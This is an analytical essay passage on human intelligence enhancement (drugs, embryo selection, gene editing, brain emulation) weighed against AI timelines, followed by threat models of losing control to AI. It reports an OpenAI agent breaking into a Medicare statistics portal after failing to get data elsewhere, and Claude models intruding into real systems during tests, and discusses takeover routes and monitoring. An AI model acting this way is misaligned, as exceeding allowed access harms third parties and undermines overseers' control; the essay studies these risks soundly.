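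Even these gains can disappear in harder tasks. In 2017 Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before 15-minute games against a computer. The drugs made the players think for longer, so they lost more games on time and scored no better overall. In the games they finished in time, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On stimulants people worked harder but chose less well, and those who had done best on the placebo tended to fall below average.

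Brain stimulation usually means passing a weak current through the scalp to change how readily neurons fire. In 2015 Horvath and colleagues pooled single-session experiments and found no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking. Repeated sessions look more promising. Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day over four days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later. That result is useful for ageing, but it doesn't show that stimulation would make people better at research.

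The main obstacle is that nobody knows what to change in a healthy adult brain to make it much better at thinking. Brain-computer interfaces don't solve this, since so far they have mostly restored lost abilities. School has a better record than any of these methods. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points.

### Choosing among embryos

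In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and someone has to choose which to transfer to the womb. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that genetic tests can reliably find an extra chromosome or the mutation behind sickle cell disease. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants each make a tiny difference to it. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly large studies have linked it to the trait. A company calculates each embryo's score from a few of its cells, and the parents can pick the embryo with the highest score.

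The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is

$$\text{gain}=E_n\times 15\times\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

where *E*ₙ is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because siblings' scores have only half the variance of strangers' scores. With ten embryos, *E*ₙ is 1.54. If *R*² is 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 points.

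| *R*² | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain, so choosing from a hundred would give only 1.6 times the gain of choosing from ten. More accurate scores help more, but quadrupling *R*² only doubles the gain.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in a paper published in 2014. Its abstract, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* (2013), describes human ability as a major input to scientific progress. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that picking the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. This matches the bottom row of the table, since they assumed a score that captured about half the variation in IQ. No score has come near that, so their figure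 is better read as a ceiling.

Five years later, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real polygenic score, which predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. The researchers randomly paired the men's genomes on a computer and simulated ten offspring for each of 500 pairs. Choosing the offspring with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points. With five embryos, the typical number from one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

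An average gain guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents using a much better genetic score to choose among ten embryos. Even if that score and the parents' own IQs together captured every genetic influence, the child would have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the population average. The researchers also checked 28 large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

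### What the companies claim

At least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, now sell embryo scores for intelligence. Orchid Health is more cautious and calculates only health risks, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF. Its latest claim is a 14.3-point difference in predicted IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, points out that this is the gap between the best and worst embryos, and cites an outside estimate that the gain over an average embryo is closer to 5 points. The best and worst of ten are, on average, equally far from the average embryo, so even Nucleus's figure implies a gain of only about 7 points. By the formula, a 7-point gain requires a score that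 predicts 19% of the variation in IQ, and a 5-point gain requires 9%.

Herasight has published more of its evidence. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.36 standard deviations better on a short reasoning test. Comparing siblings is the right kind of check because they share a family background. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly reflected family wealth or ethnic group, which doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos. Herasight's score predicted results only slightly better among unrelated people, where the figure was 0.41.

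The test had just 13 questions, so luck affected the results and made the genetic score look less accurate than it was. When Herasight corrects for this, 0.36 becomes 0.46. With ten embryos, the correction raises the expected gain from about 6 points to 7. With twenty, the gain would be 9, which matches the highest figure that *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) attributes to a Herasight scientist. The correction is reasonable in principle, because genes affect ability rather than luck on the day, but it depends on knowing how unreliable the test is. Herasight also keeps secret how it builds the score, so outsiders can't fully check its accuracy.

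Critics and companies therefore disagree less than the advertising suggests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, puts the upper bound on the gain from selecting among ten embryos at 6 points, which existing scores did not reach.

Couples rarely get the best case, because not every embryo leads to a birth and they often end up using their second or third choice. Suppose a couple has five embryos and transfers them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth. With an *R*² of 0.10, the expected gain falls from 3.9 points to 2.2. Older women usually produce fewer embryos, which reduces the gain further.

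Selecting for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. Nucleus offers to screen for up to 2,000 traits, according to *Want a tall, smart child?*. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits that the scores predict equally well, they get half the gain in each that they would get by selecting for it alone.

Martschenko and Trejo (2026) object in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that scores work poorly for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Herasight's figures support this. Its score had about two thirds of its usual effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. Carmi Lab warns about side effects, since some variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. Herasight found no increase in autistic traits among American children aged 9 and 10 with high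 scores, which is reassuring about autism but doesn't address anorexia.

Professional bodies remain opposed. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rules out selecting for non-medical traits and, even for disease, wants the tests confined to supervised research. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), an advertising watchdog concluded in September that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Britain, France and Germany ban this kind of selection, though Martschenko and Trejo say there are loopholes.

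Nobody has yet measured the adult IQ of people whose parents chose them this way, because the oldest are still small children. Every figure above is a prediction based on adults, siblings or simulations. For a couple starting now, the evidence supports a gain of at most 2 to 7 points.

Embryo selection could still matter if many people used it, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. About 2% of American babies, or roughly 72,000 a year, come from IVF. If their IQs followed the usual distribution without selection, about 97 of them would score above 145. If selection raised all their IQs by 5 points, about 276 would. An extra 180 exceptionally able people a year could be valuable to science, but that is few compared with the millions of AI instances that one company can already run.

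### Editing and repeated selection

Selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that two parents produce, while editing could change the genes themselves. CRISPR, the best-known method, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a protein to a matching place in the DNA, which the protein then cuts. Newer versions can swap single letters of DNA without cutting both strands.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. No one has edited an embryo to raise intelligence, so there is no measured effect.

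The difficulty is the number of edits. Suppose each one added 0.3 IQ points and had a 1% chance of seriously damaging the genome. Fifty edits would add 15 points, but 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of the embryos would have at least one serious error. Doctors could test the embryos and discard damaged ones, but editing sometimes changes only some of an embryo's cells, and the few cells they test may not match the rest. Researchers also often don't know which variant in a stretch of DNA has the effect. A polygenic score can predict IQ using a variant that merely tends to accompany the important one, but editing that variant would not raise IQ.

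Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Preventive, a company backed by Sam Altman, still raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Edited people would pass the changes on to their children, and D'Agostino (2026) says in *Optimized Offspring* that the effects on the species remain unclear.

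Repeating selection in the laboratory might avoid some of these problems. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes how scientists would choose the best embryos from a batch, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Several generations of selection could fit into a few years, and the total gain could reach several standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 65 points, before allowing for diminishing returns.

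The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this with mice, but the human version would have to be extremely reliable, because errors could build up with each round. Estimates of such large gains are also less trustworthy, because polygenic scores come from people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody with such an extreme mixture has ever lived.

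### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would preserve it, cut it into slices much thinner than a cell, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron and its connections. They would then need to know how every kind of neuron and connection behaves, and have a computer powerful enough to run the model. The living person would gain nothing directly, because the emulation would be a separate mind.

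In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly included the nerve cord, which brought the count to about 166,000 neurons. The same year, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly one five-hundredth of the whole, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's brain.

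Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to simulate nearly the whole fly brain. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when they reached a threshold. When the team activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This was impressive for such a simple rule, but the model could not learn or form memories. In 2025 another team simulated a mouse cortex of almost 10 million neurons on a supercomputer. They built it from typical measurements of many mice, so it did not emulate any particular mouse.

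The hardest part of emulating a brain is turning a map of it into a working mind. A map shows the wiring but little about how strongly each connection acts, how that strength changes with experience, or how hormones affect the brain. Scientists published the wiring of a tiny worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not reproduce everything it does. The volume of data is another problem. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain filled 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would need over a million times as much. Nothing in this record suggests that human emulation is close without a great deal of help from AI.

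### A researcher born in 2028

Embryo selection is the only method parents can already pay for that could permanently raise a person's intelligence. A couple who started IVF in 2027 might have a child in 2028. That child would finish university at about 22, begin research around 2050, and probably not lead a project until later in the 2050s.

The obvious objection is that AI will get there first. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months, by mid-2028, when the child would be a newborn. Naam's horizons for real work inside AI companies are shorter by a factor of 40, but that is only a little over five doublings, which would add about 19 months, and the child would still be a toddler.

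Extrapolating any exponential trend is risky, and many forecasts have been slower. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, three years before our child would start work. The date in the 2022 survey was 2060, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year, well before the achievements of 2026. Forecasts could also move later if progress stalled or governments stopped it.

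Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research into genetic enhancement, accepts much of the objection. He grants that his preferred methods would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. His reply is that nobody should be so confident that it will. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is *h*, the chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is

$$(1-h)^t$$

| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait (years) | Chance of reaching 2050 without AGI |
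|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 48% |
| 5% | 14 | 29% |
| 10% | 7 | 8% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.5% |

Someone who doubts her own forecast should use more than one row. If she is 80% sure that the yearly chance of AGI is 20%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is only 3%, she should put the probability of reaching 2050 without AGI at about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the 3% case.

Benson-Tilsen uses the same arithmetic to estimate the value of hurrying. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe from AI in 50 years, and extra work now would shorten that to 40. The extra work would reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points if the yearly risk is 5%, and by 1 point if it is 10%. He thinks even one point is worth a lot, especially as hardly anyone works on the problem.

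The argument does show that enhancement could still have value even if AI will probably come first. Its weakest part is the assumed size of the benefit, which depends on enhanced people succeeding once they arrive. It also keeps *h* constant, although a rapidly improving technology should become more likely to reach AGI each year, at least for a while. If the yearly chance started at 5% and soon rose to 20%, the child would have very little time left to contribute.

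Benson-Tilsen argues for longer timelines because he thinks AI has mostly copied skills from human examples, and is still poor at forming new concepts and learning from little data. This argument is less convincing now that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which no human example showed how to do. His stronger argument is that faster programming won't speed up the kinds of research that were never limited by programming.

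He also disputes that improving adults would be quicker. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from millions of people who already exist, whereas testing a new treatment on adult brains requires giving it to volunteers and waiting. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's. If each experiment takes a year and depends on the one before, a programme of 20 experiments takes as long as raising a child. A method that worked the first time would be much faster, though, and he would switch to adult enhancement if a large enough project existed.

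### Could AI speed up enhancement?

These dates all assume that biology advances at roughly its usual pace. AI can help with the parts of research that involve searching and calculating. Software already traces neurons through brain images, which people once did by hand, and AI can suggest new drugs or better gene-editing proteins. Dario Amodei argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

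Some of the missing data has never been collected, and AI can't fill it in. Better polygenic scores require genetic data from people who have also taken good intelligence tests, and UK Biobank's test took only a few minutes. But testing a million people properly might take only two or three years, because the study could test adults instead of waiting for children to grow up.

Clinical trials would take longer. Part of their length comes from the weakness of the treatments. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations reliably, a trial needs roughly

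$$\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A drug that added 3 IQ points, or 0.2 standard deviations, would need about 400 people per group. One that added 15 points would need only 16. If AI found treatments that worked much better, researchers could confirm the benefit quickly with a few dozen volunteers.

Harm is harder to rule out quickly. A side effect that takes five years to appear can't be observed sooner, however capable the researcher or AI looking for it. Regulators accept serious risks from a drug for a fatal cancer, but they would probably want longer follow-up before approving a drug to make healthy people smarter, because healthy people have much more to lose. AI might predict some side effects from simulations or animal data, but its predictions would have to be right many times before regulators relied on them instead of waiting.

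Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. If AI made the laboratory work instant, the drug would arrive after eight years, 1.5 times as fast. A new method of selecting or editing embryos might take three years of laboratory work, then a year for IVF and pregnancy, then 22 years for the child to grow up and start research. Removing the laboratory work would shorten the wait from 26 years to 23. A gifted child with an excellent AI tutor might start research at 16 instead of 22, which would save six years but still leave 16 years between birth and starting research.

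AI could speed up brain emulation the most, because an emulation would start with an adult's knowledge instead of taking years to grow up. Scanning could also run on many microscopes at once. But the volume of data and the gaps in neuroscience make emulation the hardest of these projects to begin with.

Relying on AI to develop enhancement sooner also has a problem. An AI that could work out within a few years how to make adults much more intelligent, or how to emulate a human brain, would be better at neuroscience than any living neuroscientist. It could probably do most of the research that people had hoped to enhance themselves for. Enhancement would then arrive in time only for jobs that people had deliberately kept from AI.

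## What does each model imply about losing control to AI?

Keeping some jobs for people works only if people can enforce that decision. People lose control of AI when they can no longer correct it, stop it or take back its power. That could happen in a week or over several decades.

Katja Grace's 2022 critique for AI Impacts sets out the usual argument that people will lose control to AI. The argument claims that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and that many of those goals will clash badly with what people want because alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend) is difficult. It also claims that the systems will be capable enough to get their way. The models of capability matter mainly for this last claim, and each implies a different danger.

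### One system against everyone

In the intelligence-based model, a single system could be enough for humans to lose control, because a system that thinks much better than any person or group will end up with more money, tools and allies. Precautions would not contain it for long, since it could find weaknesses their designers had missed. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can't say which move will beat her, but she can be almost sure of losing. On this view, safety depends almost entirely on the system's goals.

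However, chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI starts with no property, vote or legal rights. Grace knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually outweigh every other disadvantage. Elephants, for example, are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is modest given how far they are above most of the population. One reply is that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace responds that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. But practice explains much of that gap, so it is poor evidence about general intelligence.

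Her more important objection is that humans succeeded through shared knowledge and cooperation rather than individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the ocean because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of people and has banks and the internet to help him deal with strangers. An AI as clever as a person would, on its own, be in Alice's position. Even an AI twice as clever as anyone else would not get technology twice as good as everyone else's. It would buy the same things as Bob, only more of them. The Manhattan Project still took years with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists ever, working on it.

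Grace is right about where human power came from, but her point is only partly reassuring. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, so they start with much of Bob's inheritance. Grace guesses that AI will also be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She makes an exception for fields where a whole society can do no more than its best member. If no individual can solve a mathematics problem of a certain difficulty, humanity can't either, and the first AI to solve one overtakes everyone at once. The Jacobian conjecture looks like such a case, but building a new weapon doesn't, because most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories.

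In a single-tweet reply to Grace, Nate Soares wrote that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is the molecular machine that builds proteins inside a living cell. Engineers could not come close to designing one from scratch, yet every bacterium makes thousands of them from common materials. Soares's point is that some enormous powers may be out of reach only because nobody has worked out how to get them. An AI that worked it out might not need a hundred thousand workers.

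The ribosome proves that such machinery is possible, but it doesn't prove that thinking is all we lack to build it. Evolution produced the ribosome by trial and error, without thinking. AI can now predict the shapes of many proteins, and determining each one used to take months or years of laboratory work, so thinking can replace some experiments. But the software was trained on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and someone with a laboratory would still have to make whatever an AI designed. Soares gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would need a whole society's labour, but it would still need access to the physical world.

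### Agents against people with tools

Grace also doubts that agents will be far ahead of people who use AI that has no goals of its own. She grants that an agent can fit every step of a job to the final aim and can use its abilities without the delay of consulting a separate tool. But she thinks the delay matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. A person who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to get out a calculator. If the gap is small for important work, AI would gain power slowly, and governments could respond by, for example, subsidising human involvement.

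Soares answered that systems without goals "can exist but won't matter". Events since 2022 mostly support him. Grace described a possible future where customers mainly wanted systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. But companies now sell agents, because customers want the whole job done. In chess, people working with programs eventually lost their advantage over programs playing alone.

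Grace also distinguishes between two ways a system could pursue a goal, and this distinction has lasted better. A system that tried to maximise one thing regardless of the consequences would have a reason to take control of everything that might help. A system could instead behave like an employee whose job is to make a supermarket profitable, and never consider taking control. Most of what agents do today looks like the employee's behaviour, although an employee can also break the rules to get a job done.

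Slow gains can still add up. Suppose AI systems own a share *s* of the world's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by a fraction *r* each year. They will own half of everything after

$$t=\frac{\ln\frac{1-s}{s}}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. If they start with 0.1% and the ratio grows by 10% a year, this takes about 72 years. At 50% a year, it takes 17.

The calculation assumes that AI keeps what it earns. Grace points out that the money will probably go to the owners instead, in which case the systems' own share need not grow at all. That makes a gradual takeover harder, but only if the owners make their own decisions. Someone who lets an AI manage all her investments has handed over much of the power her money brings, even though the account is still in her name.

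### What a system can reach

In the tool-based model, the danger depends on what an AI has access to, including people willing to act for it. A mediocre system in charge of a power grid could do far more damage than a brilliant one with no access.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put the main limits on AI's power outside the AI system. One of their reasons is that a model often has no information about what its work is for. A marketer and a fraudster can send the same persuasive email, but an email filter or a bank's fraud check has information the model lacks. They also borrow methods from other fields, such as the computer security rule that each user should get only the access a task requires. And they expect organisations to try an AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early.

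The difficulty is that access makes an agent useful. A firm that keeps an engineer for the last tenth of each job will be far slower than a rival that gives AI the whole job. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. He may well be right, but then people could give up a great deal of control through decisions that each look normal.

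Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness is bad for business. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, lost its permit to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Such penalties are much weaker when nobody notices the harm or the company responsible doesn't have to pay for it.

Gloor argues that technology makes a quick takeover easier. A superintelligence today would find factories, payment systems and billions of connected computers already in place. Many of those computers run the same software, so an attack that works on one often works on a million others. The tool-based model is therefore much less reassuring about an AI in a modern economy than about an isolated one. Vinding fairly replies that everyone else has better tools too, but this helps only if people use those tools for defence in time.

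### The Medicare breach

An incident involving an OpenAI agent in June 2026 showed how much control over AI can depend on outside defences. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Asked to research medical spending, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or kept access.

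People responded far more slowly than the agent had acted. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, nearly two months after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Nobody there looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's handling of the incident.

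The case fits the tool-based model best. The agent's task was dull, and nothing in the published account suggests that it was seeking power. It could reach the portal because it was online, and it got in because the portal had a flaw. Intelligence also mattered, since a less capable agent might not have found the flaw. Scale mattered too, because if an agent does something like this once in 100 million runs, a company should expect it to happen about ten times in a billion.

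The breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside limits matter, but it also shows how easily those limits fail. Australia suffered most of the harm from a mistake that a company on another continent made and took weeks to notice.

Limits can also fail when a developer thinks they are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. No human team could have read that many, so Anthropic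 had to trust an AI even to check whether the limits had held.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of bad goals, but later backed away from that letter. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach those systems, but a better-aligned model might still have realised that they were real and stopped.

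### If people were closely connected to AI

The interface-based model is the most hopeful. Under it, people with a fast link to their computers could share AI's advantage, and an AI that worked as an extension of someone's mind would not be a rival that could take control from her.

A person whose brain is linked to an AI could still take control from other people. The first people with such a link would have a large advantage over everyone else, so the danger would come from a small group of connected people rather than from AI alone. A link that could write to the brain would also give an AI, or the company running it, a new way to influence the user.

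The hope is doubtful if conscious thought is as slow as it seems to be. The AI would then do nearly all the thinking, and the person would approve conclusions she had no time to examine, so her control would be only formal. Competition would also give her a reason to approve them faster and faster.

The Medicare breach gives the interface-based model little support, because an implant would not have helped a person who wasn't watching the agent. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, so apparently nobody was following the agent's work closely enough to notice at the time.

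### Many copies of an ordinary mind

If copying matters most, people could lose control to AI even if no system were cleverer than they are, as Karnofsky argued. Copying would also answer much of Grace's objection about the Manhattan Project, because even though one AI can't replace a hundred thousand people, that many copies might do the part of their work that isn't physical.

Copies would also remove an old safeguard. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to go along, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model are not independent, because if one would go along with the plot, most of the others probably would too.

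The same similarity could protect people, since a thousand copies of a well-aligned model would probably all refuse. Copying therefore makes it much more important to get each model right, because any flaw the developer misses will be in every copy.

Grace objects that the danger depends on how much thinking AI does in total, and on how much of that serves the AI's own ends. By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI could run about 7 million instances, about 0.2% of the number of workers in the world. Nearly all of them are doing what users ask. If AI's share grows slowly, people will have time to learn from small failures. This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could take over, but it becomes weaker the faster the number of copies grows.

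She also argues that the case for AI risk proves too much, because it applies equally well to corporations. Large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, but they have not taken over the world. Soares replied that people "can't stack into superintelligent corps", meaning that a company does not think much better than its best employees. A more basic difference is that companies consist of people, who have lives outside the firm and can refuse orders. A company made of AI copies, like the one Dwarkesh Patel imagines, would lack that restraint, so the record of human companies is weak evidence about how it would behave.

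### Why the risk is still low

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the danger from its own models. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

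METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed opinion on Anthropic's evidence rather than an independent investigation.

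METR (2026) had given some idea of those limits in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier AI research projects that take several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended task it chose poor measures of success. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the model's full capability.

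This evidence favours the intelligence-based model more than the Medicare breach does. METR based its judgement mostly on what the models could not yet do. If outside limits were what kept people safe, it should have found Anthropic's safeguards convincing. Outside limits could still work, since METR only judged that Anthropic's were not good enough to rely on. An agent's capability also depends on its tools, so limited capability is not purely a matter of intelligence.

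Limited capability is also the protection that AI companies are working hardest to remove. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models in early December could complete tasks about two and a half times as long as the best models in mid-July.

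## Could augmented people lower the risk from AI?

If AI's limited capability stops protecting people, they will need another safeguard, and augmenting human abilities is one candidate. Supporters make three separate claims: augmented people could match AI and so keep it in check, solve alignment before the solution is needed, and govern AI more wisely.

The claims differ greatly in how much augmented people would have to achieve. They would have to keep improving as fast as AI does to match it, but would only have to succeed once to solve alignment. Governing AI wisely might take no new ideas, since people are already clever enough to decide against building a dangerous system, but getting every company and country to stick to that decision is harder.

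Yudkowsky and Soares want people to become smarter because they hope smarter people could solve alignment. They see little chance that augmented people could match AI, and compare them to a cyborg horse.

### Getting alignment right the first time

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who can't even tell reliably whether a solution would work. The world survived alchemists' mistaken belief that they were learning to turn lead into gold, but they don't expect it to survive a mistake about a superintelligence. Researchers would therefore have to be right before they could fully test their answer.

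That requires extraordinary judgement. Suppose a share π of proposed solutions would work, and a researcher accepts a working proposal with probability *h* and a flawed one with probability *f*. The chance that a proposal she accepts would work is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one proposal in a thousand would work, and a reviewer accepts every good one and 5% of the flawed ones, only about 2% of the proposals she accepts would work. For 90% of them to work, she could accept no more than about one flawed proposal in 9,000. The same arithmetic applies when an AI writes the proposals, and an AI trying to mislead her would make the flaws harder to spot.

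Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann could judge this well, because they would notice their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But great intelligence has not reliably prevented such errors. Isaac Newton, for example, spent decades on alchemy. Newton may have been below the level they have in mind, but nobody has met a person above it, so their hope is an extrapolation.

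Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. That would be an IQ of 205, far higher than any test can measure. Embryo selection might now add 2 to 7 points, which is at most half of one standard deviation.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI companies. They imagine many enhanced people working for years or decades during a halt in AI development, so they want frontier development shut down first. The AI Futures Project makes a milder proposal, to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay might help if someone found a way to enhance adults, but it is too short for embryo selection, because a child born in 2028 would be only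 12 in 2040.

### Enhanced people or automated researchers?

The main alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the two approaches in a series of essays. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he uses the term "enhanced human labor" for human work of much higher quality than any available now, whether from biological changes, external tools or whole brain emulation. Its main attraction is that enhanced people would have human motives by default, while engineers have to instil suitable motives in an AI.

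Carlsmith still prefers automation. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people can build the aligned superintelligence without help, they can also build the automated researchers, which would then finish the work much faster.

On this argument, enhanced people matter most if expert-level research isn't enough, however much of it AI does. Carlsmith adds that anyone who believes this needs to explain why enhanced people would do better. One possible explanation is that the solution requires an insight beyond any living expert, which a million more experts might not find. He also warns that enhancement would probably take a long time to develop, and that enhanced people other than emulations would still work slowly. He supports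 careful work on enhancement but thinks relying on it would be unwise.

Automated research has already had some success. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to fix ten alignment failures in other models. For deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while methods from human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60%, for example, its score would have risen to 94% with Claude's methods and to 68% with the researchers' methods. Claude's best methods also worked on tests it had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

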